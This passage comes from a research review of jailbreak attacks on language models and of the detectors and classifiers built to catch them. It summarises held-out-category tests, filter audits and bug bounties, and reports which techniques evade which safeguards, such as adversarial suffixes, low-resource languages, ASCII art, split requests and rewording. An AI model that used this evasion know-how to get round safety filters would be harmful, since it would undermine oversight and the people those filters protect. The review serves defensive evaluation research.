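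Those hours don't include the time an attack circulates before anyone notices it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a system that maintains its own stores of known attacks, automates part of the search. It collects prompts from public datasets and summarises new research papers on jailbreaks at intervals its operators choose, such as weekly or monthly. It could still miss attacks like the "Anarchy" prompts, which took more than three months to spread beyond Discord.

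### When a taxonomy gains a category

Taxonomies also change over time, and a new category can look like evidence of a new technique. The first version of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Bi and colleagues, October 2024) divided attacks into four families. The fourth version, which covers work up to 2026, has six. The table shows roughly how the two sets of families correspond.

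| First version | Fourth version |
|---|---|
| Prompt-based | Human-crafted; optimisation-based |
| Model-based | Model-exploiting |
| Multimodal; multilingual | Cross-modal and cross-lingual |
| – | Autonomous agent-driven |
| – | Reasoning-exploiting |

Part of this is reorganisation, as the survey now follows *JailbreakRadar* in sorting by how attackers produce prompts, which separates handwritten prompts from those that a search produces. The taxonomy in *JailbreakRadar* itself grew from four categories covering 13 attacks in an early draft, titled *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), to six covering 17 in the published version. The number of categories is a poor measure of how much attackers have invented, because it also depends on which attacks researchers collect and how they sort them.

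In the agent-driven family of attacks, an AI system finds and carries out jailbreaks with little human help. Peng and colleagues call this a "critical paradigm shift", citing a 2026 experiment in which reasoning models jailbroke other models through conversation, with an overall success rate of 97%. But PAIR had already used one language model to write prompts against another, and the survey's first version listed PAIR among prompt-based attacks.

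*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system for turning published attacks into working tests, separates the "search strategy" for finding prompts from the "carrier strategy" that packages the request. In these terms, agents are a new search strategy, but the carrier may still be an ordinary role play. Agents can also find unfamiliar carriers, which would need their own technique labels.

Even if agents only reuse old techniques, they could speed up drift. The survey describes attacking models with one billion parameters that succeed against much larger ones. If small models can do this with little compute, attackers can produce new wording much faster than the users of JailbreakChat did in 2023, and weekly retraining may be too slow.

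The reasoning-exploiting family is more mixed. One of its attacks, Chain-of-Lure, splits a request into questions and embeds them in a story. The survey's first version already included attacks that split up requests, and attacks that use fiction are even older. Another attack in the family, H-CoT, gives the model an altered version of its own reasoning. H-CoT cut the refusal rate from 98% to below 2% on several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3.

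H-CoT has a better claim to being new, because it targets the intermediate reasoning that these models write before they answer. Its other methods are familiar. The prompts use an educational pretext, and their invented text, presented as the model's own, resembles the faked earlier turns that Timm and colleagues already record. One way to decide whether H-CoT needs its own category would be to train a detector on prompts with faked turns and test it on prompts with faked reasoning. If the detector caught the faked reasoning, a defender could treat H-CoT as a new use of an old technique. Otherwise, the defender would need separate examples of H-CoT, even if the taxonomy filed both kinds of prompt under the same name.

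## Whether detectors catch techniques they were not trained on

The experiment suggested for H-CoT is a held-out-category test, which estimates how well a detector will catch a technique that attackers use before anyone has added it to a taxonomy. If detectors caught most such attacks, slow updates to the taxonomy would do much less harm.

To hold out role play, researchers would:

1. label a collection of jailbreaks by technique and set aside every role play, including the flight instructor
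2. train the detector on the remaining jailbreaks and on harmless prompts
3. choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate (FPR) on other harmless prompts, including some ordinary role plays
4. measure the true-positive rate (TPR) on the role plays they set aside
5. return some of the role plays to the training data, train again, and test on the rest

The last step shows how much of a low score is due to novelty. If a detector catches 60% of role plays when trained without any and 62% when trained with some, role plays are hard for it to detect even when they aren't new. Most of the studies below leave this step out.

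### Ways the test can mislead

A held-out category may have a near-duplicate in the training data. Three of the twelve families in *Beyond AUROC*, by Tehabsim and colleagues, contain persuasive rewrites and differ only in which model wrote them. A detector trained on two of these would have trained on most of what is in the third. One remedy is to hold out related categories together. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, by King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), does this for attacks on AI agents, sorting 12 kinds of attack into seven groups. One group contains three ways of stealing data, so a detector tested on any of the three has not trained on the other two.

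A detector may also catch a held-out category because it has the same goal as the categories used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt. When the researchers held out each of four attack families in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks, with no false positives among about 1,000 harmless prompts per test. But the attacks in all four families ask for the system prompt in some way, so a detector could do well by recognising that request. Jailbreaks in general have no such request in common.

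Some tests hold out payloads but use the same jailbreak technique in training and testing. Suppose a detector is trained on the flight-instructor prompt with questions about paper aeroplanes, then catches the same prompt with questions about paper boats. The detector has generalised to a new request, but reporting this as generalisation to new attacks would overstate the result, because the technique is the same.

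Tehabsim and colleagues put 850 different harmful requests into the template of SAA, an attack that ends with a suffix found by automated search. At a target false positive rate of 5%, the MTK detector on Llama-3 caught 96.9% of the prompts without the suffix and 0.7% with it. A test that varied only the requests could have produced either result, depending on whether its template included the suffix.

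Detectors can also learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Researchers often take attacks from some datasets and harmless prompts from others, so formatting differences can reveal the label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets, about two-thirds of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from a model's internal activity with 96.6% accuracy.

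Fomin then held out one dataset at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912, and across four models it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. On a dataset of attempts to extract a password, the Llama probe had 99.5% accuracy when trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 79.4% when it was not. Fomin tried seven standard ways of making the probes less dependent on the source, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

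*False Sense of Security* (2025) found even larger drops. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 points on unfamiliar data, and in the worst case a probe mislabelled nearly everything.

Holding out a dataset changes the technique, the payloads and the formatting at once, so it can't show how much each affects the detector's performance. It may still predict performance in deployment better than holding out a category does, because all three also change together in deployment.

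### A text classifier tested on five categories

The most encouraging result comes from *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model with only 110 million parameters, on the forum prompts in JailbreakHub and the 78 jailbreaks that Liu and colleagues sorted into categories in 2023. When the training data included every category, the model caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average over 30 runs. The researchers then held out each of five categories from the training data in turn.

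| Held-out category | What the prompt does | Labelled examples | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful one | 38 | 100% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on an administrator mode | 22 | 100% |
| Simulate jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if jailbroken | 34 | 96% |
| Character role play | Gives the model a part to play | 112 | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | Argues that breaking the rules is morally right | 10 | 92% |

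Hawkins and colleagues attribute the differences to how similar each held-out category was to those left in training. The first three categories all belong to a "privilege escalation" group, so whenever one was held out, the other two remained in training. Ethical appeals are the most distinct, and the classifier missed more of them than of any other category. King's design would have held out the whole group together, which would have been a harder test.

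The paper doesn't report a false positive rate, but its accuracy figures imply an upper limit. If the test sets kept the original mix of about nine harmless prompts per jailbreak, 99% accuracy means the false positive rate was at most roughly 1%, and a rate of 1% would still be high for a large service.

The category labels are a bigger problem. The 15 categories have only 272 labelled examples in total, but the data contained 1,483 jailbreaks, so another set of BERT classifiers labelled more than four in five of them. Hawkins and colleagues describe those classifiers as more than 80% accurate. That is weak evidence that they can recognise a rare category, because a classifier that never used the ethical-appeal label would have been right on more than 90% of the labelled prompts.

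Wrong labels could have affected the result in two ways. First, some prompts in the ethical-appeal test set may not have been ethical appeals, but this probably matters little. If a fifth of them were really familiar kinds of jailbreak, which the detector catches 98.3% of the time, its catch rate on the real ethical appeals would still be about 90%. Second, some real ethical appeals may have stayed in the training data under another label, in which case the technique was not held out. It's hard to say how much this would have helped the detector without relabelling the data by hand.

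The researchers also enlarged the data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. If they did this before labelling, the labelling classifiers could have put two versions of the same prompt in different categories, with one version in the training set and the other in the test set. JailbreakHub already contained many lightly edited copies of the same jailbreak.

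Even if the labels were perfect, the five categories would share much of their vocabulary. Hawkins and colleagues found that jailbreaks often mentioned OpenAI, ethics, guidelines and DAN. An ethical appeal that discusses OpenAI's guidelines therefore uses words found in hundreds of the role plays the detector was trained on. The researchers left out foreign-language attacks and strings of random characters, which contain none of this vocabulary.

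This is reasonable evidence that a classifier trained on forum jailbreaks will catch other forum jailbreaks, including some that use rhetorical strategies absent from its training data.

### Probes that predict which attacks will work

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled experiment on a different question. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests, tested the resulting prompts on five open models, and used HarmBench's classifier to label which attempts succeeded. They then trained probes to predict success from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

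Every method used the same requests, so a probe's failure on a held-out method could not be due to new requests. The methods were also easy to label because a program had applied each one.

The researchers held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. The table shows the accuracy of the linear probes.

| Model | All attack methods in training | Average on held-out methods |
|---|---|---|
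| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 41% |
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% |

More complex probes did not fix this. Across all models and types of probe, the held-out averages ranged from 41% to 79%.

Kirch and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing, but that baseline may be too low. The training data had equal numbers of successes and failures, whereas the held-out sets seem to contain all 300 attempts with a given method. If so, always predicting failure would have been right at least about 65% of the time on Gemma, where no method succeeded more than about 35% of the time. That is well above the probe's 47%.

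These probes were not attack detectors, which have to separate attacks from harmless prompts and should flag failed attacks too. Two attacks could work for quite different reasons and still both look nothing like an ordinary request. The result therefore doesn't contradict Hawkins and colleagues or show that detectors that read a model's internal activity must fail on new techniques.

The result from Kirch and colleagues bears more directly on taxonomies that sort attacks by cause. Many of the 35 methods come from *Jailbroken*, which attributes them to two causes. If each cause corresponded to one simple pattern in the model's activity, a probe trained on several attacks with the same cause should have transferred to another attack with that cause. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the model, but acknowledge that a common feature might exist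 in a form their probes couldn't detect. A more direct test would be to hold out all the attacks attributed to one cause and compare transfer within and between causes, which their dataset would allow.

### Auditing finished products by category

A company that buys a detector usually can't retrain it with one category of attack left out, but it can measure the detection rate for each category. This shows which attacks get through, but not whether the detector missed them because it wasn't trained on them, since the developer may not have disclosed the training data.

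*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested nine detectors and filters, four in two versions, against nine attacks on Llama-3-8B. The table shows the share of attacks that each of four of them flagged from the prompt. WildGuard is a fine-tuned moderation model, and GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it decides.

| Type | Attack | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
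|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Forum jailbreaks | 100% | 44% | 97% | 99% |
| Optimisation-based | GCG | 92% | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| | AutoDAN | 58% | 52% | 98% | 99% |
| Generation-based | LLM-Fuzzer | 100% | 32% | 100% | 98% |
| | TAP | 6% | 54% | 94% | 93% |
| Implicit | DrAttack | 6% | 16% | 50% | 64% |
| | Requests in Bengali | 0% | 5% | 20% | 65% |
| Multi-turn | ActorAttack | 0.5% | 3% | 24% | 26% |
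| | X-Teaming | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |

Prompt Guard's results varied too much across the nine attacks for an average to be informative. It caught every forum jailbreak but almost none of the implicit or multi-turn attacks. It also caught all of LLM-Fuzzer's prompts but only 6% of TAP's, though both are "generation-based", so the category predicted its results poorly in this case. LLM-Fuzzer mutates human-written templates, and the defences that Chu and colleagues tested also caught attacks of that kind easily.

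A detector can also perform differently on attacks with the same name. Prompt Guard stopped AutoDAN completely in Chu's tests but caught 58% of it in Wang's, where the researchers had run their own version of the attack against Llama-3.

A missed attack does no harm if the model refuses anyway. Prompt Guard missed every request in Bengali, but only 4.4% of those requests succeeded on Llama-3 without a detector. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack over many turns, succeeded 91% of the time, and no detector tested caught more than 29% of its attacks. An audit should report both how often a detector misses a category and how often the missed attacks work.

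A test of detectors on unfamiliar techniques should also report false positives. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, and one version of another detector, SelfDefend, flagged 22.1% of them. Those prompts are much harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so the rates in normal use would probably be lower.

Fomin ran a similar audit that included a probe tested on a dataset it was not trained on. The probe's threshold here is the stricter of the two Fomin reports.

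| Detector | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| Linear probe, dataset held out | 64.7% | 59.5% | 3.7% |

Llama Guard recognised nearly all the harmful requests that came without an exploit, but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. The probe caught about twice as many jailbreaks at a similar false positive rate, even though the other detectors may have had the advantage of seeing some of these datasets in training.

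### Twelve attack families, none of them in training

Tehabsim and colleagues published the most detailed of these studies in November 2026. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal activity: MTK, a linear probe, GradSafe and HiddenDetect. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces with those of safe and unsafe examples, and HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal.

For two of the detectors, MTK and the probe, the study works like a strict held-out-category test, though it was not described as one. Both learned from 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful requests, none of which came from the twelve attack families, so they had to recognise harmful requests inside unfamiliar kinds of exploit.

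The researchers set the thresholds on real users' prompts, because thresholds set on curated instructions produced far too many false positives. The table shows the average TPR over the twelve families at a target FPR of 1%, with the average AUROC in brackets. It also includes a simple perplexity filter, which flags improbable text.

| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
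|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% (0.935) | 17.4% (0.962) | 16.0% (0.943) | 36.9% (0.912) |
| GradSafe | 22.0% (0.937) | 20.0% (0.947) | 17.8% (0.786) | 21.3% (0.806) |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% (0.893) | 1.2% (0.591) | 0.8% (0.626) | 26.8% (0.930) |
| Linear probe | 36.3% (0.950) | 41.6% (0.938) | 28.6% (0.881) | 18.8% (0.889) |
| Perplexity filter | 17.1% (0.574) | 16.0% (0.595) | 12.3% (0.588) | 8.5% (0.521) |

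The best average true positive rate was 41.6%, and the detector that achieved it did not have the best AUROC. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.962 and the perplexity filter had 0.595, not much better than guessing, yet they caught almost the same share of attacks. The filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models but few attacks from the other families, so it could be a useful addition to a detector that misses SAA.

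This comparison shouldn't be read as a ranking, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect and, for three of the models, GradSafe.

### How a high AUROC hides a missed family

MTK's AUROC of 0.942 for SAA on Llama-2 means that, on average, 5.8% of harmless prompts scored above an SAA attack. To flag an attack at an FPR of 1%, a detector has to score it above all but 1% of harmless prompts. The least that a given AUROC guarantees is

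TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / FPR.

At an FPR of 1%, an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50%. With an AUROC of 0.99 or below, the TPR could be zero, and every average in the table is below 0.99. The actual TPR is often much higher than the minimum, because some attacks score far above others. SAA is close to the worst case because its prompts resemble one another and get similar scores, which is also why MTK's detection rate on Llama-2 was so sensitive to the threshold.

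Averaging over attack families can also hide cases where a detector barely distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts. The linear probe on Llama-3 had an average AUROC of 0.938, but its AUROC for SAA alone was 0.586, so no choice of threshold would have helped much with SAA.

The problem extended beyond SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues counted how many of the 16 pairings of detector and model had at least one attack family with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR under 20% at a target FPR of 5%. They ignored families with fewer than 50 prompts. Eleven pairings did, and nine still did without SAA. In eight of those nine, requests in Zulu were among the missed attacks.

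The TPRs measure the share of attack prompts a detector flagged, and many of those prompts might have done no harm. When the researchers checked 40 answers that HarmBench's classifier had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The researchers also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, so it would probably catch a smaller share of prompts from a determined attacker.

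### Adding examples of a missed family

When a detector misses a family of attacks, an obvious response is to add examples of that family. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, which they built from prompts that were not in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They then reset the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate.

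In each cell of the table, the first number is the TPR for SAA and the second is the average for the other eleven families.

| Model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-shaped replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |

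On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The control shows that losing 200 ordinary examples did not cause that fall. On Llama-2, however, the ordinary replacements lowered detection of the other families just as much, so the SAA examples themselves do not seem to have lowered it further.

With all twelve families weighted equally, the trade slightly raised average detection on three models, including Llama-3, where it rose from 72% to 75%. On Mistral, the average fell sharply, from about 47% to 11%, and SAA detection fell too.

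A developer who adds a new category to a detector therefore needs to retest all the old ones. The trade-off may be specific to detectors like MTK, which compare each prompt with a fixed number of references. A larger classifier trained on more data might handle both the old and new categories. Jiang and colleagues found that training on combined attacks also cut the success rate of DAN prompts. This is some evidence that adding attacks to training data can help against others, although they trained a model to refuse rather than a detector to flag attacks.

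MTK's results also depended on chance. With the settings its developers released, it caught every SAA attack on Mistral. Over 50 random seeds, its median detection rate was 30.3%, and when Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference prompts, the rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The released seeds ranked first or second by average AUROC on all four models. A single reported detection rate for a category may therefore reflect the examples the developer happened to draw as much as the method.

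### Does similarity to the training data explain the results?

The simplest explanation for the range of results is that detectors catch attacks that resemble their training data, which fits many of the findings. AdvGuard caught nearly every attack when the attacks all had the same goal. Hawkins' classifier did very well on categories similar to those in its training data and slightly worse on ethical appeals. Piet and colleagues' detector, trained on human-written prompts, did badly on nonsense strings. The detectors in *Beyond AUROC*, which were not trained on any of the attacks, caught fewer than half of them at a false positive rate of 1%. But these studies used different detectors, data and thresholds, so the pattern is only suggestive.

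Similarity between attacks also has to be judged by how the detector represents the text, and a category's name or position in a taxonomy may be a poor guide to that. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed each prompt with a short instruction asking the model to classify it, and applied the probe to the model's activity at the end of the instruction. On Gemma-4-12B, this raised the AUROC for attacks from a held-out source from 0.74 to 0.93. The attacks and the training data were the same, but the model now represented harmful prompts from different sources more similarly.

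The choice of labels in the instruction made little difference. Asking Llama to sort prompts into "malicious" and "benign" raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points across nine datasets, and using "A" and "B" instead raised it by 3.6. The improvement was small on Qwen, where the probes already transferred well.

Textual similarity to the training data does not easily explain why a detector catches attacks on one model and misses them on another. With nearly the same method and reference data, MTK caught 75.2% of the Zulu requests on Llama-3 and 3.4% on Llama-2, at a target FPR of 5%. On one held-out dataset of instructions hidden in tool output, Fomin's probe caught 98.9% of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. The attacks' distance from the training data may differ between models, but that can explain the results only if someone measures the distance before seeing the detection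 rates.

The Mistral result is a more direct counterexample. Adding references shaped like SAA should have brought the training data closer to the attack, but MTK then caught fewer SAA prompts. MTK flags prompts whose pattern of neighbours differs from that of harmless prompts. SAA prompts already had unusually many harmful neighbours on Mistral, but unusually few on the other three models. The added references could therefore have affected detection differently on Mistral, though the researchers did not establish exactly why it got worse.

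In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a few hundred safe and unsafe inputs, each combining text with a picture, but on no attacks. Across three models and five attacks, they report AUROCs of at least 0.9997. By the formula above, that guarantees a TPR of at least 97% at an FPR of 1%, provided the harmless inputs are like those in the test. Similarity to known attacks can't explain this success, since the detector saw none in training.

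Their explanation is that the attacks fool the model's final layers but leave traces of the unsafe request in earlier ones. That may be right, and attacks that use images may leave clearer traces than text-only attacks. But a detector could also get results this close to perfect by recognising where the inputs came from, as Fomin's probes did in cross-validation. Holding out the sources of the harmless inputs, as well as the attacks, would help to separate the two explanations.

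Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models and small detectors. Most of the models have between two and twelve billion parameters, and Prompt Guard and BERT have around a hundred million. None of these studies tested the classifiers that protect systems such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and those classifiers may generalise much better. However, using a bigger model may not be enough to improve generalisation. When Fomin repeated part of the held-out-dataset test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.910, almost the same as with eight billion.

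## Detectors that look for harm instead of technique

A defender could respond to these misses by detecting harmful content instead of techniques. An attacker can replace the novel's flight instructor with a ship's captain or a retired engineer, but any useful answer still has to explain how to fold the aeroplane. A detector that recognised folding instructions would work whatever the story, so defenders wouldn't have to update it when attackers invented a new one.

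Detecting harm instead of technique works only if the content attackers want changes more slowly than their techniques. That content must also be visible somewhere in the prompt or the answer, and a detector must be able to distinguish it from harmless content on the same subject.

Slow change is a reasonable assumption for a narrow subject such as chemical weapons. It is weaker for a company that enforces many rules, such as Sangfor, where half the threats Ming and colleagues detailed were new harm categories. But a company usually knows when it adds a rule, while attackers don't announce a new exploit.

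### Split, disguised and dual-use requests

Attackers can hide harmful content by splitting it up. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers by scattering fragments of a question through harmless-looking material, such as computer code, and having the model put them together. Such attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it had to reassemble the fragments. But this only helps when all the fragments are in one conversation. The attackers in the Talos logs who divided a job between sessions left no single exchange for a detector to flag.

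Disguising the content makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, first plainly and then through two attacks that combined splitting with disguised answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker who needs correct instructions would therefore get much worse help. However, the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

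Content with legitimate uses is harder for these detectors to classify. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested filters that wrongly flagged requests for a history of bomb technology and for a poem about the Holocaust. A better detector could avoid those mistakes by analyzing the text more closely. But a request to test a server for weaknesses has the same content whether or not the user owns the server, so a detector can't determine from the content alone whether the request is harmful.

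### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic has used the harm-based approach against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trained its first system:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
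2. A model with no training to refuse writes requests that cover the list, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other models and programs vary these examples. They translate and paraphrase them, and they apply known jailbreak techniques, both singly and in combination.
4. The researchers give the unrestricted model descriptions of known techniques and have it write new attacks, including long prompts and conversations with several turns.
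5. They fine-tune one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives. The answer classifier gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

To cover a new kind of harm, the researchers change the rules and generate new data.

Lists of techniques therefore still matter in the third and fourth steps. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved as they used more kinds of variation, although the variations included translations and paraphrases as well as jailbreak techniques. They also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, which is a rule about technique. However, the procedure needs only a varied list of techniques and would work just as well if nobody had sorted them into categories.

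### What attackers did against them

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single attack that gets the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in a set. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed an attack that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed.

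Instead of hiding a harmful question inside an exploit, the most successful attackers mostly reworded it until it looked innocent, or drew out very long answers that happened to include some of the information the graders were looking for. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks. This roughly fits the harm-based argument, because when a detector ignores the exploit, attackers have to change the harmful content itself. Those changes also made the answers less useful. On a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts, even a model with no training to refuse gave a harmful answer only about 16% of the time.

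Sharma and colleagues then built a system that covered only chemical weapons, needed less compute and produced many fewer false positives. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations not used in the data-variation step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts by itself and more than 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

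This is much better than small detectors did on unfamiliar techniques, and it is the best evidence here that harm-based training generalises. But the test covered only ten questions, and the researchers used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, which may have made the result look better. Covering more harms also seems to cause more false alarms. With rules for all four kinds of weapon, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic.

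The paper reports no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges that someone found one in a bug bounty on the first system. Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bug bounties on four designs for the 2026 successor. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

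| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

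The reduction in compute is very large, but the improvement in robustness is less certain than it looks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions, the payments and the protected models also changed between programmes.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find one for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the last design may therefore partly depend on who tested it.

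### Why "at least one filter" is a weak standard

Anthropic's classifiers cover a few subjects and protect the company's own models. Xin and colleagues tested six publicly available filters on a wider range of harms. They applied ten published attacks to 417 harmful requests, using seven models, and where possible ran each filter on both the prompt and the answer. They concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly every technique.

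The table shows the share of attacks on GPT-4o that four of the filters caught at either stage. The last row shows how often each filter flagged harmless requests on similar subjects.

| Attack | How it works | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard | GradSafe | o3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting | 50% | 52% | 53% | 96% |
| TAP | Rewriting along several branches | 65% | 72% | 79% | 98% |
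| Crescendo | Escalation over several turns | 77% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| DrAttack | Splitting up the request | 50% | 83% | 10% | 97% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewording inside a scenario | 61% | 97% | 3% | 99% |
| CodeChameleon | Encoding inside a coding task | 59% | 87% | 0% | 98% |
| Harmless requests | No attack | 5% | 6% | 12% | 14% |

Prompt Guard, one of the two filters missing from the table, caught nearly every attack at the prompt stage but also flagged every harmless request. A filter that flags everything will always be the "at least one" that detects a technique, so its results can't show whether the technique is detectable. Fomin measured a false-positive rate of only 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2, so the version and settings evidently matter a lot.

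Without Prompt Guard, the conclusion depends largely on o3. It caught nearly all the attacks, which supports the idea that a capable model can recognise harm in many forms. But it also flagged 14% of the harmless requests and took about seven seconds per sample. The harmless requests were deliberately close to harmful ones, so o3's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

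A company also can't choose its filter after seeing which technique an attacker uses. It could run several filters and block anything that any of them flags, but their false alarms would add up. Together, the four filters in the table would block between 14% and 37% of these harmless requests. The rate would be 14% if the other filters' mistakes were all among o3's, and 37% if no two filters made the same mistake.

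Xin and colleagues also used attacks designed to defeat a model's own refusals, not to get past filters, and the number of queries was limited. As the researchers argue, the results are a good reason to doubt success rates measured on unprotected models. But they are much weaker evidence about attackers who can see when a filter has blocked them and try again.

### General models as judges

BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, gives a more detailed comparison of judges that look for harm and detectors built for jailbreaks. The benchmark labels a harmless request inside a jailbreak as harmless, so a detector that reacts only to the exploit will have a high false-positive rate. The researchers asked each general model whether the prompt was harmful, without mentioning jailbreaks.

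The main jailbreak dataset has 6,406 prompts built with 13 techniques. The table shows median results for 14 general models and five specialised detectors. "Psychological" combines five techniques: role play, appeals to authority, hypothetical scenarios, nested fiction and appeals to human-like weaknesses.

| Technique | General models: TPR | General models: FPR | Specialised: TPR | Specialised: FPR |
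|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 91.4% | 2.1% | 54.7% | 43.0% |
| Less common languages | 80.2% | 0.0% | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Requests inside structured data | 96.2% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 82.0% |
| Text drawn as ASCII art | 10.1% | 0.5% | 43.1% | 44.0% |
| Sensitive words broken up | 91.0% | 0.5% | 38.4% | 51.0% |
| Nonsense suffix | 90.8% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Psychological | 85.9% | 16.8% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
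| Harmless examples, then the request | 91.7% | 0.5% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Request among harmless questions | 89.4% | 1.0% | 6.5% | 5.0% |

Among prompts that used psychological techniques, the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 70.5% of the harmful ones and 70.0% of the harmless ones. It was detecting the exploit regardless of the payload. Its flags could be useful to a company that wants to know about every attempted exploit, but they would be almost no help to one that wants to block harmful requests.

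General models also sometimes flagged prompts because of the exploit rather than the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 99.5% of encoded harmful requests and 91.9% of encoded harmless ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Asking a model about harm therefore doesn't guarantee that its answer depends only on harm. The high false-positive rate for structured data may have a similar cause, because some of those prompts contain instructions to ignore safety training.

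Nearly all the general models failed on ASCII art, which forms letters out of punctuation marks. The benchmark doesn't check whether a jailbreak works on any target, so some of these misses may be harmless. If a judge can't read the drawing, a similar model may be unable to answer it.

Combining techniques led to more false alarms but did not make harmful prompts harder to detect. In a second dataset, the general models' median detection rate was 85.3% for prompts with one technique and 88.5% for prompts with three or more, while their median false-positive rate rose from 2.8% to 23.2%. The false-positive figures are only a rough guide because all the harmless prompts were variations on one sentence.

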